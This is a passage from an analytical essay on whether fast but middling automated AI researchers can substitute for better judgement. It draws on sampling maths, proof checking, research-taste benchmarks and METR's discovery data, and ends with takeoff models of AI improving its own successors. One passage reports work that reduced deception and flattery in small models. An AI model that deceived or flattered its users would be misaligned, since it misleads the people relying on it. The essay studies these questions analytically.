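He reports that statistical estimates of $\lambda$ are generally below 0.1. If so, 50 times as much accumulated research would raise productivity by less than 50%, much less than the tripling in the Q-model. But estimates this small also imply that industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of productivity growth, so they may miss much of research's contribution.

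Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, asked whether growth really needs a power law. He proved a general result about the best of $K$ independent draws, $Z_K$. If $\bar{F}(x)$ is the chance that a single draw exceeds $x$, then for large $K$

$$K\,\bar{F}(Z_K) \approx \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with an average of 1. This means that the chance of the next draw beating the record is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution. To find how fast the record rises, one only has to work out how far along the tail that chance lies. For a power law, the record grows as $K^{1/\alpha}$. For an exponential distribution, where the tail shrinks by the same proportion with every step, it grows as $\log K$, and for a normal distribution only as $\sqrt{\log K}$.

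Jones's main idea is that the number of draws can grow extremely fast. If an idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each available ingredient, 10 ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes and 20 make over a million. He shows that when researchers add ingredients at an exponential rate and evaluate every recipe, even thin-tailed distributions can give steady economic growth.

The benefit of faster thinking depends on how many more recipes it lets a researcher evaluate. If a researcher who thinks 50 times faster evaluates 50 times as many recipes, the best one improves only a little when the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail. The best recipe becomes 50 times as good if the researcher instead evaluates every recipe that can be made from 50 times as many ingredients, and recipe quality follows an exponential distribution.

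But nobody could try every recipe from even 100 ingredients. Jones replies that only the good ideas may need much attention. He cites a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and notes that chess grandmasters find good moves without working through every line of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. These replies are reasonable, but they make the benefit of having so many combinations depend on the researcher's judgement. A middling researcher who can't tell which combinations are promising has to test the bad ones too.

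The patent record gives some support to the recipe model. Kortum had to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but by 2019 the number was 186,000. One text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. Jones takes this as evidence that progress comes from a growing number of small improvements, as thin tails imply, instead of a steady number of large ones. The evidence is far from decisive, because patent law has changed and the number of breakthrough patents was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980.

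### If citations are the wrong measure

An AI company wants useful methods, but citations partly measure attention. Some ways of correcting for this would not change the exchange rate. If a paper's value rose with the square root of its citations, 50 times as many papers would make the best one 1.8 times as valuable instead of three times. The middling scientist would still need 150 times as many papers to match the great one, because the papers would rank in the same order.

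The middling scientist needs fewer papers to make up for lower ability if some of the gap in $Q$ comes from fame or from working in a popular field. If the great scientist's fourfold advantage is a twofold advantage in ability, doubled by reputation, the middling scientist would need only about ten times as many papers, and a 50-fold speedup would be more than enough.

Some of a paper's luck may also be luck in getting noticed, and correcting for that weakens the case for speed. If half the variance in luck is unrelated to a paper's value, extra attempts are less likely to produce an unusually valuable one. To overcome the original fourfold advantage, the middling scientist would then need about 2,000 times as many papers instead of 150 times. So it isn't clear whether a better measure would favour speed or ability.

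### Attempts that overlap, and finding the best one

The formulas for the best result assume independent attempts, but a researcher may keep having similar ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine language models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new research idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas connected separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Ideas of the same broad type can still differ in substance, but this result suggests that 5,000 ideas from one model would cover less ground than 5,000 independent ones.

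Some overlap between attempts would do little harm. Jones notes that if the similarity between draws fades quickly as they get further apart in the sequence, blocks of draws can be treated as independent draws. If every ten papers are worth one independent attempt, a researcher with 50 times as many papers still has 50 times as many independent attempts. Overlap is much worse if the researcher keeps returning to the same few hundred ideas, because the best result then stops improving.

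Attempts at a given problem also share its difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that when enough problems have a success rate close to zero, the unsolved share eventually falls only as a power of the number of attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a similar formula. If the exponent were −0.3, for example, 50 times as many attempts would still leave 31% of the previously unsolved problems unsolved. If every attempt at every problem instead had a 1% chance of success, going from 100 attempts to 5,000 would cut the unsolved share from 37% to almost zero.

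The best result also has to be recognised. Yano and colleagues studied cases where a language model answers a question many times and an imperfect scoring model picks the final answer. More attempts can make that choice worse. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the highest score among many attempts will usually belong to a wrong answer.

Suppose correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. By Yano and colleagues' approximation, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at around 260 attempts. A fast researcher that judges results poorly could run into the same problem, unless it has a reliable test such as a proof checker.

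### Results that build on one another

The least realistic assumption is that every attempt starts from scratch. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave an open language model 25,600 independent attempts at each of several problems and kept the best. They then gave the same model the same number of attempts in 50 rounds, letting it start from earlier solutions and retraining it on its results after each round.

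On one task, writing a fast program for an Nvidia H100 chip, the best program from independent attempts ran in 5,390 microseconds. The best from the successive rounds, which built on earlier attempts, ran in 1,161, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a past competition. On a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, where a lower number is better, the previous record was 0.380924. Independent attempts beat it with 0.380906, and successive ones went further, reaching 0.380876.

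Retraining improves the model itself, so these gains don't come from speed alone. But an unchanged model can also build on its earlier attempts. In the same study, a program that fed earlier solutions back to an unchanged model beat independent attempts on two of three mathematics problems. It did worse on the third, the Erdős problem, where length limits may have hurt it. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), unchanged models that kept written lessons from earlier attempts scored better than retrained models on all five mathematical tasks tested.

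Kortum left this kind of building out of his model to keep it simple. Jones includes it by letting each new idea become an ingredient for later ones, as telephones and semiconductors were for the smartphone. Including it can completely change how fast the best result improves. Suppose one attempt in 100 improves the best result so far by 5%, and these improvements multiply. After 5,000 attempts, the result is 11 times better than at the start, and after 10,000 it is more than 130 times better. No fixed distribution in the table gives gains that accelerate like this.

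Real improvements usually get harder to find, so such growth would not continue indefinitely. It also requires quick feedback. In the mathematics experiments, each attempt's code had at most ten minutes to run, and a computer scored the result automatically. If each attempt required a week-long training run and the runs had to happen one at a time, 5,000 attempts would take about 96 years, however fast the researcher thought.

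## What automated researchers have achieved by volume and by judgement

Mathematics gives researchers quicker feedback than most fields because a computer can check a proof. AI systems now produce mathematical results in bulk. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. An unreleased model found the results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

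Some of the 372 were only partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts complete solutions at 63% and special cases at another 27%. On those figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level.

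### Was it speed or better thinking?

The volume came mostly from the number of problems attempted, not from repeated attempts at each one. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, including them brings the cost to between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem with a result.

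Speed alone doesn't easily explain this. The LessWrong commenter estimates that a language model works about 300 times faster than a person, which would make three hours of its time equivalent to about five weeks of a human career. Mathematicians have surely spent longer than that on the famous problems in the release, so the model seems to have used its time more productively or started with more knowledge. The comparison is weaker for obscure problems, since people may never have spent five weeks on them.

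People had also done some of the judging in advance, since an open problem is one that mathematicians have already stated and thought worth solving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar point in its August 2026 analysis *How much has discovery accelerated?*. METR says that many AI discoveries began with generic prompts, but that these can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the solutions.

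The hardest results took more effort. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Volume still seems to help on the hardest problems, at least when the model is very capable.

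Someone could separate the effect of volume from that of ability by giving an older model the same 4,000 problems, with 50 or 1,000 attempts at each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't easily make one themselves.

Clark's *Automating AI Research* describes an older project in which a team of mathematicians used a version of Google's Gemini to attempt around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions, a yield of about 2%, and judged one of them interesting. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, about five attempts at each would have raised the yield to OpenAI's 9%. But the older model probably had almost no chance of solving some of the problems, and extra attempts would have done little for those. The two projects also used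 different lists of problems, so the fivefold gap isn't a clean measure of progress.

### What a checker is worth

Making many attempts produces many failures, and somebody has to tell the failures from the hits. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, and a checker passes every right answer but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If a model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that this answer is right is

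$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

More attempts will eventually get an answer past the checker, but they won't make that answer more likely to be right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Average attempts needed with a perfect checker | Answers right if 1% of wrong ones pass | Answers right if 10% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 9% |
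| 10% | 10 | 92% | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 99% | 91% |

With a perfect checker, the weakest model in the table needs 50 times as many attempts as the strongest, so working 50 times faster fully makes up the difference. If the checker accepts one in every 100 wrong answers, half of the weakest model's accepted answers are wrong, however fast it works. The strongest model is right just as often on its first attempt, without a checker.

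Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this limit in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), a study of language models that retry programming problems until their code passes a set of tests. The tests can miss errors, and weaker models' wrong programs were more likely to pass, so no number of attempts would have made these models as accurate as a sufficiently strong model on its first try. When the researchers counted a wrong answer as worse than no answer, the best number of attempts was usually below ten. The models are long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones whenever the checker is imperfect.

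A proof checker comes close to the perfect case. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. When OpenAI tried the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge earlier that year, it had less evidence that its solutions were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The company first counted six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

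Someone still has to make sure the computer has checked the right theorem. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. It looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the two sides are equal when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero. A Lean expert would spot this quickly, but other statements are much harder to read. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

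Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, Xena found around 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, the code for a paper that proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary from the paper.

Checking a proof can also take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had put into Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Xena describes running out of memory while trying to check it, and succeeding only on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Machines do this work instead of referees, which makes it practical to search through thousands of attempts.

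A proof checker doesn't measure importance. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. He added that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Whether people or AI do this work, a correct proof isn't enough to show which of the 372 results contain a useful idea. Leech and colleagues considered the zeta-function paper's result unprecedented, but thought there was little new in its methods. The paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

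In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that the success might reflect clever use of Lean and artificial training data, and might not generalize beyond fields where a computer can verify the answer. The worry is reasonable for AI research, where many answers can't be checked the way a proof can. Tests of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments provide some evidence on this worry.

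### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI systems on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The system under test proposes experiments and draws conclusions from them. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code, to minimise the effect of programming skill on the score. Each run has 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, and only one experiment can run at a time.

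Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two tried each task, with the same computing budget and the same AI programmer but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured each AI system by

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed}}{\text{computing time the AI system needed}}$$

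for reaching the same score. A multiplier of 2 means that the AI system needed half as long on the same chip.

The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it could typically match 40 hours of the best expert's work in about 17 hours. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

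Final scores have improved much more slowly. Measured as progress beyond a deliberately simple solution, and ignoring how much computing each system used, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real if most of an expert's improvement comes early and the last few percent take many hours, because a slightly better system can then save a lot of time without ending up far ahead. So the three-month figure measures how fast systems reach a level that experts have already reached, and is weaker evidence of how much further they can go.

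The AI systems also had weaknesses that an expert would notice. The strongest human runs began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to check its results. The AI systems also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 final solutions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the 40-hour tasks as to the AI systems.

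### Can more thinking replace a better model?

TasteVal limits the computing power for experiments, but not how much a system can think within 120 hours of elapsed time. A high score could therefore come partly from the amount of thinking. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn ran the older Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of effort. They then made a version that could not sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished.

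The multiplier rose with the amount of thinking. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking used experiments 1.38 times as efficiently as Opus 5.0 at its highest ordinary setting, although the margin of error, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. It was also the only version of Opus 5.0 that Jaffe and Sherburn couldn't statistically distinguish from the newer Opus 5.5, though its runs cost 42% more.

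This is close to a direct test of whether a weaker AI researcher can compensate by thinking more, and the result shows that it can to a modest extent. That supports the hope that a fast researcher with scarce experiments could use its waiting time to choose better ones. But the gain equalled only about 1.4 months of recent model progress, and Opus 5.0 was already a strong researcher. The result gives no reason to think that GPT-4 could rise from 0.03 to 2.3 by thinking longer.

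Older models also made poor use of extra experiments. Many struggled to improve much on their first working solution and spent the rest of their budget adjusting its settings. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 21% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 still improved their solution, compared with 43% of runs by Fable 5.1. If this pattern is general, better researchers gain more from speed, because weaker ones stop benefiting from extra time sooner.

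### When the score is hidden

TasteVal makes checking easy because the system can see its score on practice data after each experiment. Real research often has no such score, so Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks, in which the systems saw no scores and didn't know how the final score would be calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts never tried the harder versions.

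The systems tried to build their own tests in nearly every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden test would be. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good test is also part of research taste, and Opus 5.0, the better model, seems to have done it better.

Predicting an experiment's result can make it unnecessary to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Always guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and randomness in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. It has fallen by about 0.05 a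 year, while models have recently improved much faster at choosing experiments.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

AI models did much worse on TASTE, a quite different test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026. In it, a model compares two research proposals in AI safety and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

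With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed every time would score within about five points of 50% two-thirds of the time. A score of 60% is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance. More strikingly, the newer models didn't improve on the older ones, while models were rapidly getting better at TasteVal.

The two tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and a system can recover from a bad idea by using each result to choose what to try next. In TASTE, a model makes a single judgement and has no experiments to correct it. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE also compares models with experts' preferences rather than with the results of carrying out the research. A model could therefore disagree with the experts and be right. People agreed with each other only 77% of the time, which suggests that many of the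 pairs were hard to judge.

Models can also do badly on paired choices for reasons unrelated to taste. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) explains that many change their answer when the two options swap places. Its test presents each of 502 questions twice, once in each order, and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that guesses at random would score 25%, and one that always picks the first option would score zero.

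*rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an AI system can pick out the best of its own ideas, which matters for how useful volume is. Each system reads a recent paper on language processing, proposes five cheap follow-up experiments, predicts their results and chooses a favourite. The predictions were better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the favourite was better than the first experiment the system wrote. If that holds more widely, having five ideas instead of one is of little use until someone tries them all.

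On average, a team of agents also proposed no measurably better experiments than a single agent running the same model. This fits the earlier point that copies of a model tend to share its mistakes.

The largest of these studies, *IdeaTaste* (2026), collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models. It gave the models only literature from before 2026, then compared their proposals with what researchers in four fields published that year. The models often took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts compared proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected chance of success. The AI proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, which suggests that they were generally not good ideas that people had missed.

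That is discouraging for a plan to find good ideas by generating huge numbers of them. Among 90,000 proposals there may still be some excellent ones that reviewers would undervalue, since expected success can differ from actual success. But somebody would have to find them, and the results from *rTaste* suggest that the models would not be much help.

### Research with a measurable target

AI systems do much better when they can measure success and try again. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

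This is good evidence that AI can now do some useful research better than people can, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from judgement. When a failure is easy to measure, an agent can try many remedies and keep whichever works best, even if it can't predict which that will be. An AI company has many such problems, but it also has others, such as deciding which failures to worry about, where there is nothing to measure until someone has made the choice.

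An earlier Anthropic project followed the same pattern. As Clark describes it, a researcher gave a team of agents a research direction in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to judge. The agents found techniques that beat the human baseline, but only at a small scale, and the gains did not carry over to a production model.

Better models have also made large gains on fixed tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small language-model training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Since the task stayed the same while the models changed, most of this improvement probably came from better thinking and programming rather than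 more attempts.

Clark argues that AI research needs few radical ideas. He thinks the field advances mainly because people scale up a system, find what breaks and fix it, with occasional exceptions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If he is right, many measurable improvements could take AI research a long way even if models remain poor at judging untested ideas.

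### Has discovery sped up overall?

Individual successes can mislead because companies announce their best results. METR instead used public records to look for changes in the overall rate of discovery. By August 2026, it had found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematics had accelerated somewhat, with no clear change in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods.

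| Software | Vulnerabilities reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

Searching by volume suits vulnerabilities because a program can often confirm that an attack works. But the acceleration was smaller for severe flaws than for minor ones. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, found that the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10%.

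If we count an exploited flaw as a hit, the hit rate fell by about a quarter while output rose by less than half. This would be a much steeper decline than the career data showed for individual scientists. Part of the decline may be temporary, since attackers sometimes exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery. Defenders who find flaws first may also prevent some attacks.

In mathematics, paper counts are a poor measure of progress. Monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July 2026, but METR warns against treating this as a count of discoveries. METR also checked lists of important problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance and found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence became much stronger later in the year, when AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and then,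 in November, proved the full Riemann hypothesis. That proof goes well beyond OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the zeta function. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which people had solved only one in the previous 26 years.

METR was puzzled that AI had not contributed more to optimisation, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported improving on the best known results with a simple method and little computing power. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR found five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. An AI system had also set the record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but that improvement wasn't unusually large by historical standards.

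There has since been a large advance on one of METR's examples, the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Between 1990 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known value only from 2.3755 to 2.3713. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exact value is 9/4, or 2.25. But this was a problem in pure theory with a checkable proof, so it is more like the other mathematical successes than like finding a better way to train a model.

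METR offers several possible reasons for the uneven pattern. People may have spent much more on finding vulnerabilities, AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, and some fields keep better records. AI companies may also keep their improvements secret, so public records could miss an acceleration in the research that matters most for building better AI.

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had achieved a 23% speedup in an important piece of code used to train its Gemini models. That code accounted for only a small part of the work, so Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

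## What the evidence implies for the pace of takeoff

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a small example of AI research improving the AI that does the research. The pace of takeoff depends largely on how strong this loop becomes. An AI researcher that runs 50 times faster but never changes only makes discoveries sooner, but if it uses its speed to build a faster or better successor, progress can accelerate.

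### A fixed speedup and a growing one

Forecasters often apply Charles Jones's equation for technological progress to AI software. $A$ then stands for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and $R$ for research effort per year. As before, $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Written as a growth rate, the equation is:

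$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{\delta R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as long as the one before, unless effort increases.

A fixed 50-fold speedup raises $R$ once. If experiments keep up and $\lambda$ is 1, which is reasonable for a single mind that remembers what it has tried, the company reaches every level of efficiency in a fiftieth of the time. A first doubling that would have taken 50 months takes one month. But ideas still get harder to find, and the tenth doubling takes even the fast researchers 12 years.

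The company can instead use each improvement to speed up its automated researchers, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run them twice as fast. Effort then grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Doublings get faster if $\lambda > \beta$ and slower if $\lambda < \beta$. The table assumes $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling that takes a month.

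| Case | Second doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speedup, $\beta = 0.8$ | 1.7 months | 9 months | 12 years | 29 years |
| Speed grows with efficiency, $\beta = 0.8$ | 0.9 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | 6 months |
| Speed grows with efficiency, $\beta = 1.2$ | 1.1 months | 1.7 months | 3.5 months | 20 months |

In theory, speed can compound without better thinking, since the quality of thinking stays the same in all of these cases. But this result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the company can use efficiency gains only to run more copies, and duplicated work lowers $\lambda$ to 0.5, then each doubling takes longer than the last even with $\beta = 0.8$. And if researchers became another thousand times faster, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute those experiments need.

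A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. To judge whether one is likely, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In the equation, a steady rate of progress requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

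where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If software has improved faster than effort has grown, $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and the loop should accelerate. Forethought estimates that language models become twice as efficient about every six months, both to train and to run, and concludes that this is probably faster than the growth in effort.

The comparison measures effort by the number of human researchers, but their computing power grew too. If extra chips produced some of the progress, the ratio overstates what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one way this could happen, which is that some techniques help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A hypothetical technique in the paper makes a small run 1.1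 times as efficient and a much larger run 4 times as efficient. Such a technique becomes more valuable as training runs grow, even without new research, and that gain would stop if the chips were fixed. Davidson expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. This is a guess about companies' internal practice, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

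### How speed could buy quality

Because AI research produces better AI, a fast but middling automated researcher has the indirect reach that Bostrom described. Its speed doesn't have to make up for its lower quality of thinking if it can use that speed to develop a better successor.

The fast researcher from the earlier examples finishes about 200 works a year, of which 5% are hits. Suppose that 20 hits are enough to build a successor with the same speed and a hit rate 1.5 times as high. The first generation needs two years to do this. If every later generation also needs 20 hits and raises the hit rate by the same factor, the next three take 16, 11 and 7 months. In less than five years, the hit rate reaches 25%, the figure used earlier for a great researcher. At human speed, building the first successor alone would have taken a century.

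Progress is slower if improvements get harder to find. If each generation needs twice as many hits as the last, the same four steps take 13 years, and each takes longer than the one before. The loop accelerates only if the hit rate rises faster than the number of hits required. Each generation also needs a training run, which may take months regardless of how fast anyone thinks.

A more basic requirement is that the first generation can make the needed advances. If the next step depends on an idea that a middling researcher would never have, no number of lesser successes will replace it. The automated researcher must also be able to tell whether a new system has better judgement. Otherwise it may select successors that do well on its tests but are no better at choosing research.

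For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how long human researchers would need to turn a "superhuman coder" into an AI that matches the best researcher, using the same chips. The coder would match a company's best programmer and work much faster. They gave a 15% chance that it would already have the necessary research skills, and a 55% chance that developers could teach it those skills with better training tasks, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs. They gave the remaining 30% to the possibility that closing the gap would require new scientific methods, perhaps because research is much harder to score than code.

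For the last case, they guessed 2 to 15 years of human work. They reasoned that AI had overcome many similar barriers in the past decade, citing the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero. They didn't include a case in which the researchers never succeed. That may be reasonable for a company with excellent scientists, but the main worry about middling scientists is that they might never succeed.

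The history of language models gives some reason to think that faster thinking could produce many of the needed advances. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the data work consisted of collecting more text and filtering it more carefully, which seems to require patience more than a brilliant idea. However, good filtering also takes judgement, and such small experiments would understate the value of techniques that help only at scale.

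### What AI 2027 assumes about quality

The AI 2027 forecast separates speed and quality enough to allow a rough estimate of what each contributes. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave every milestone a progress multiplier and estimated how long people would take to reach the next milestone without AI help or additional chips.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
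|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The first three kinds of AI have the same minimum speed and the same number of copies, so the multiplier rises from 5 to 250 because the AI gets better and takes over more of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make programming about 100 times faster. They still expect only a fivefold gain in overall progress, because people would still choose and interpret the experiments, which would take time to run.

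Their forecast has no multiplier for fast AI researchers of median quality, but their definitions imply one. They place the superintelligent researcher twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median, counting in doublings of the value of a researcher's labour. That double step raises the multiplier tenfold. If equal steps have equal effects, a single step is worth $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and going down one step from the superhuman AI researcher gives

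$$\frac{25}{3.2} \approx 8$$

This is close to the speed-only case, except that it also includes the extra copies.

If the company keeps building better AIs but never lets them do research, the quality of its research staff stays fixed. Dividing the human-only times by a constant multiplier then gives a rough idea of the delay.

| Quality of the AI researchers | From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | From there to artificial superintelligence | Total |
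|---|---|---|---|
| Improves as in AI 2027 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Fixed at the best human level (25) | 9 months | 3.8 years | 4.6 years |
| Fixed at the median human level (8) | 2.4 years | 12 years | 14 years |

Making AI researchers faster and more numerous, but no better, would shorten 114 years of human research to 14, which would still be an extraordinary change. Shortening it to nine months requires AI researchers that keep getting better. Even 14 years may be optimistic, because multiplying the output of median researchers doesn't account for ideas they would never have.

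### Research taste as an input

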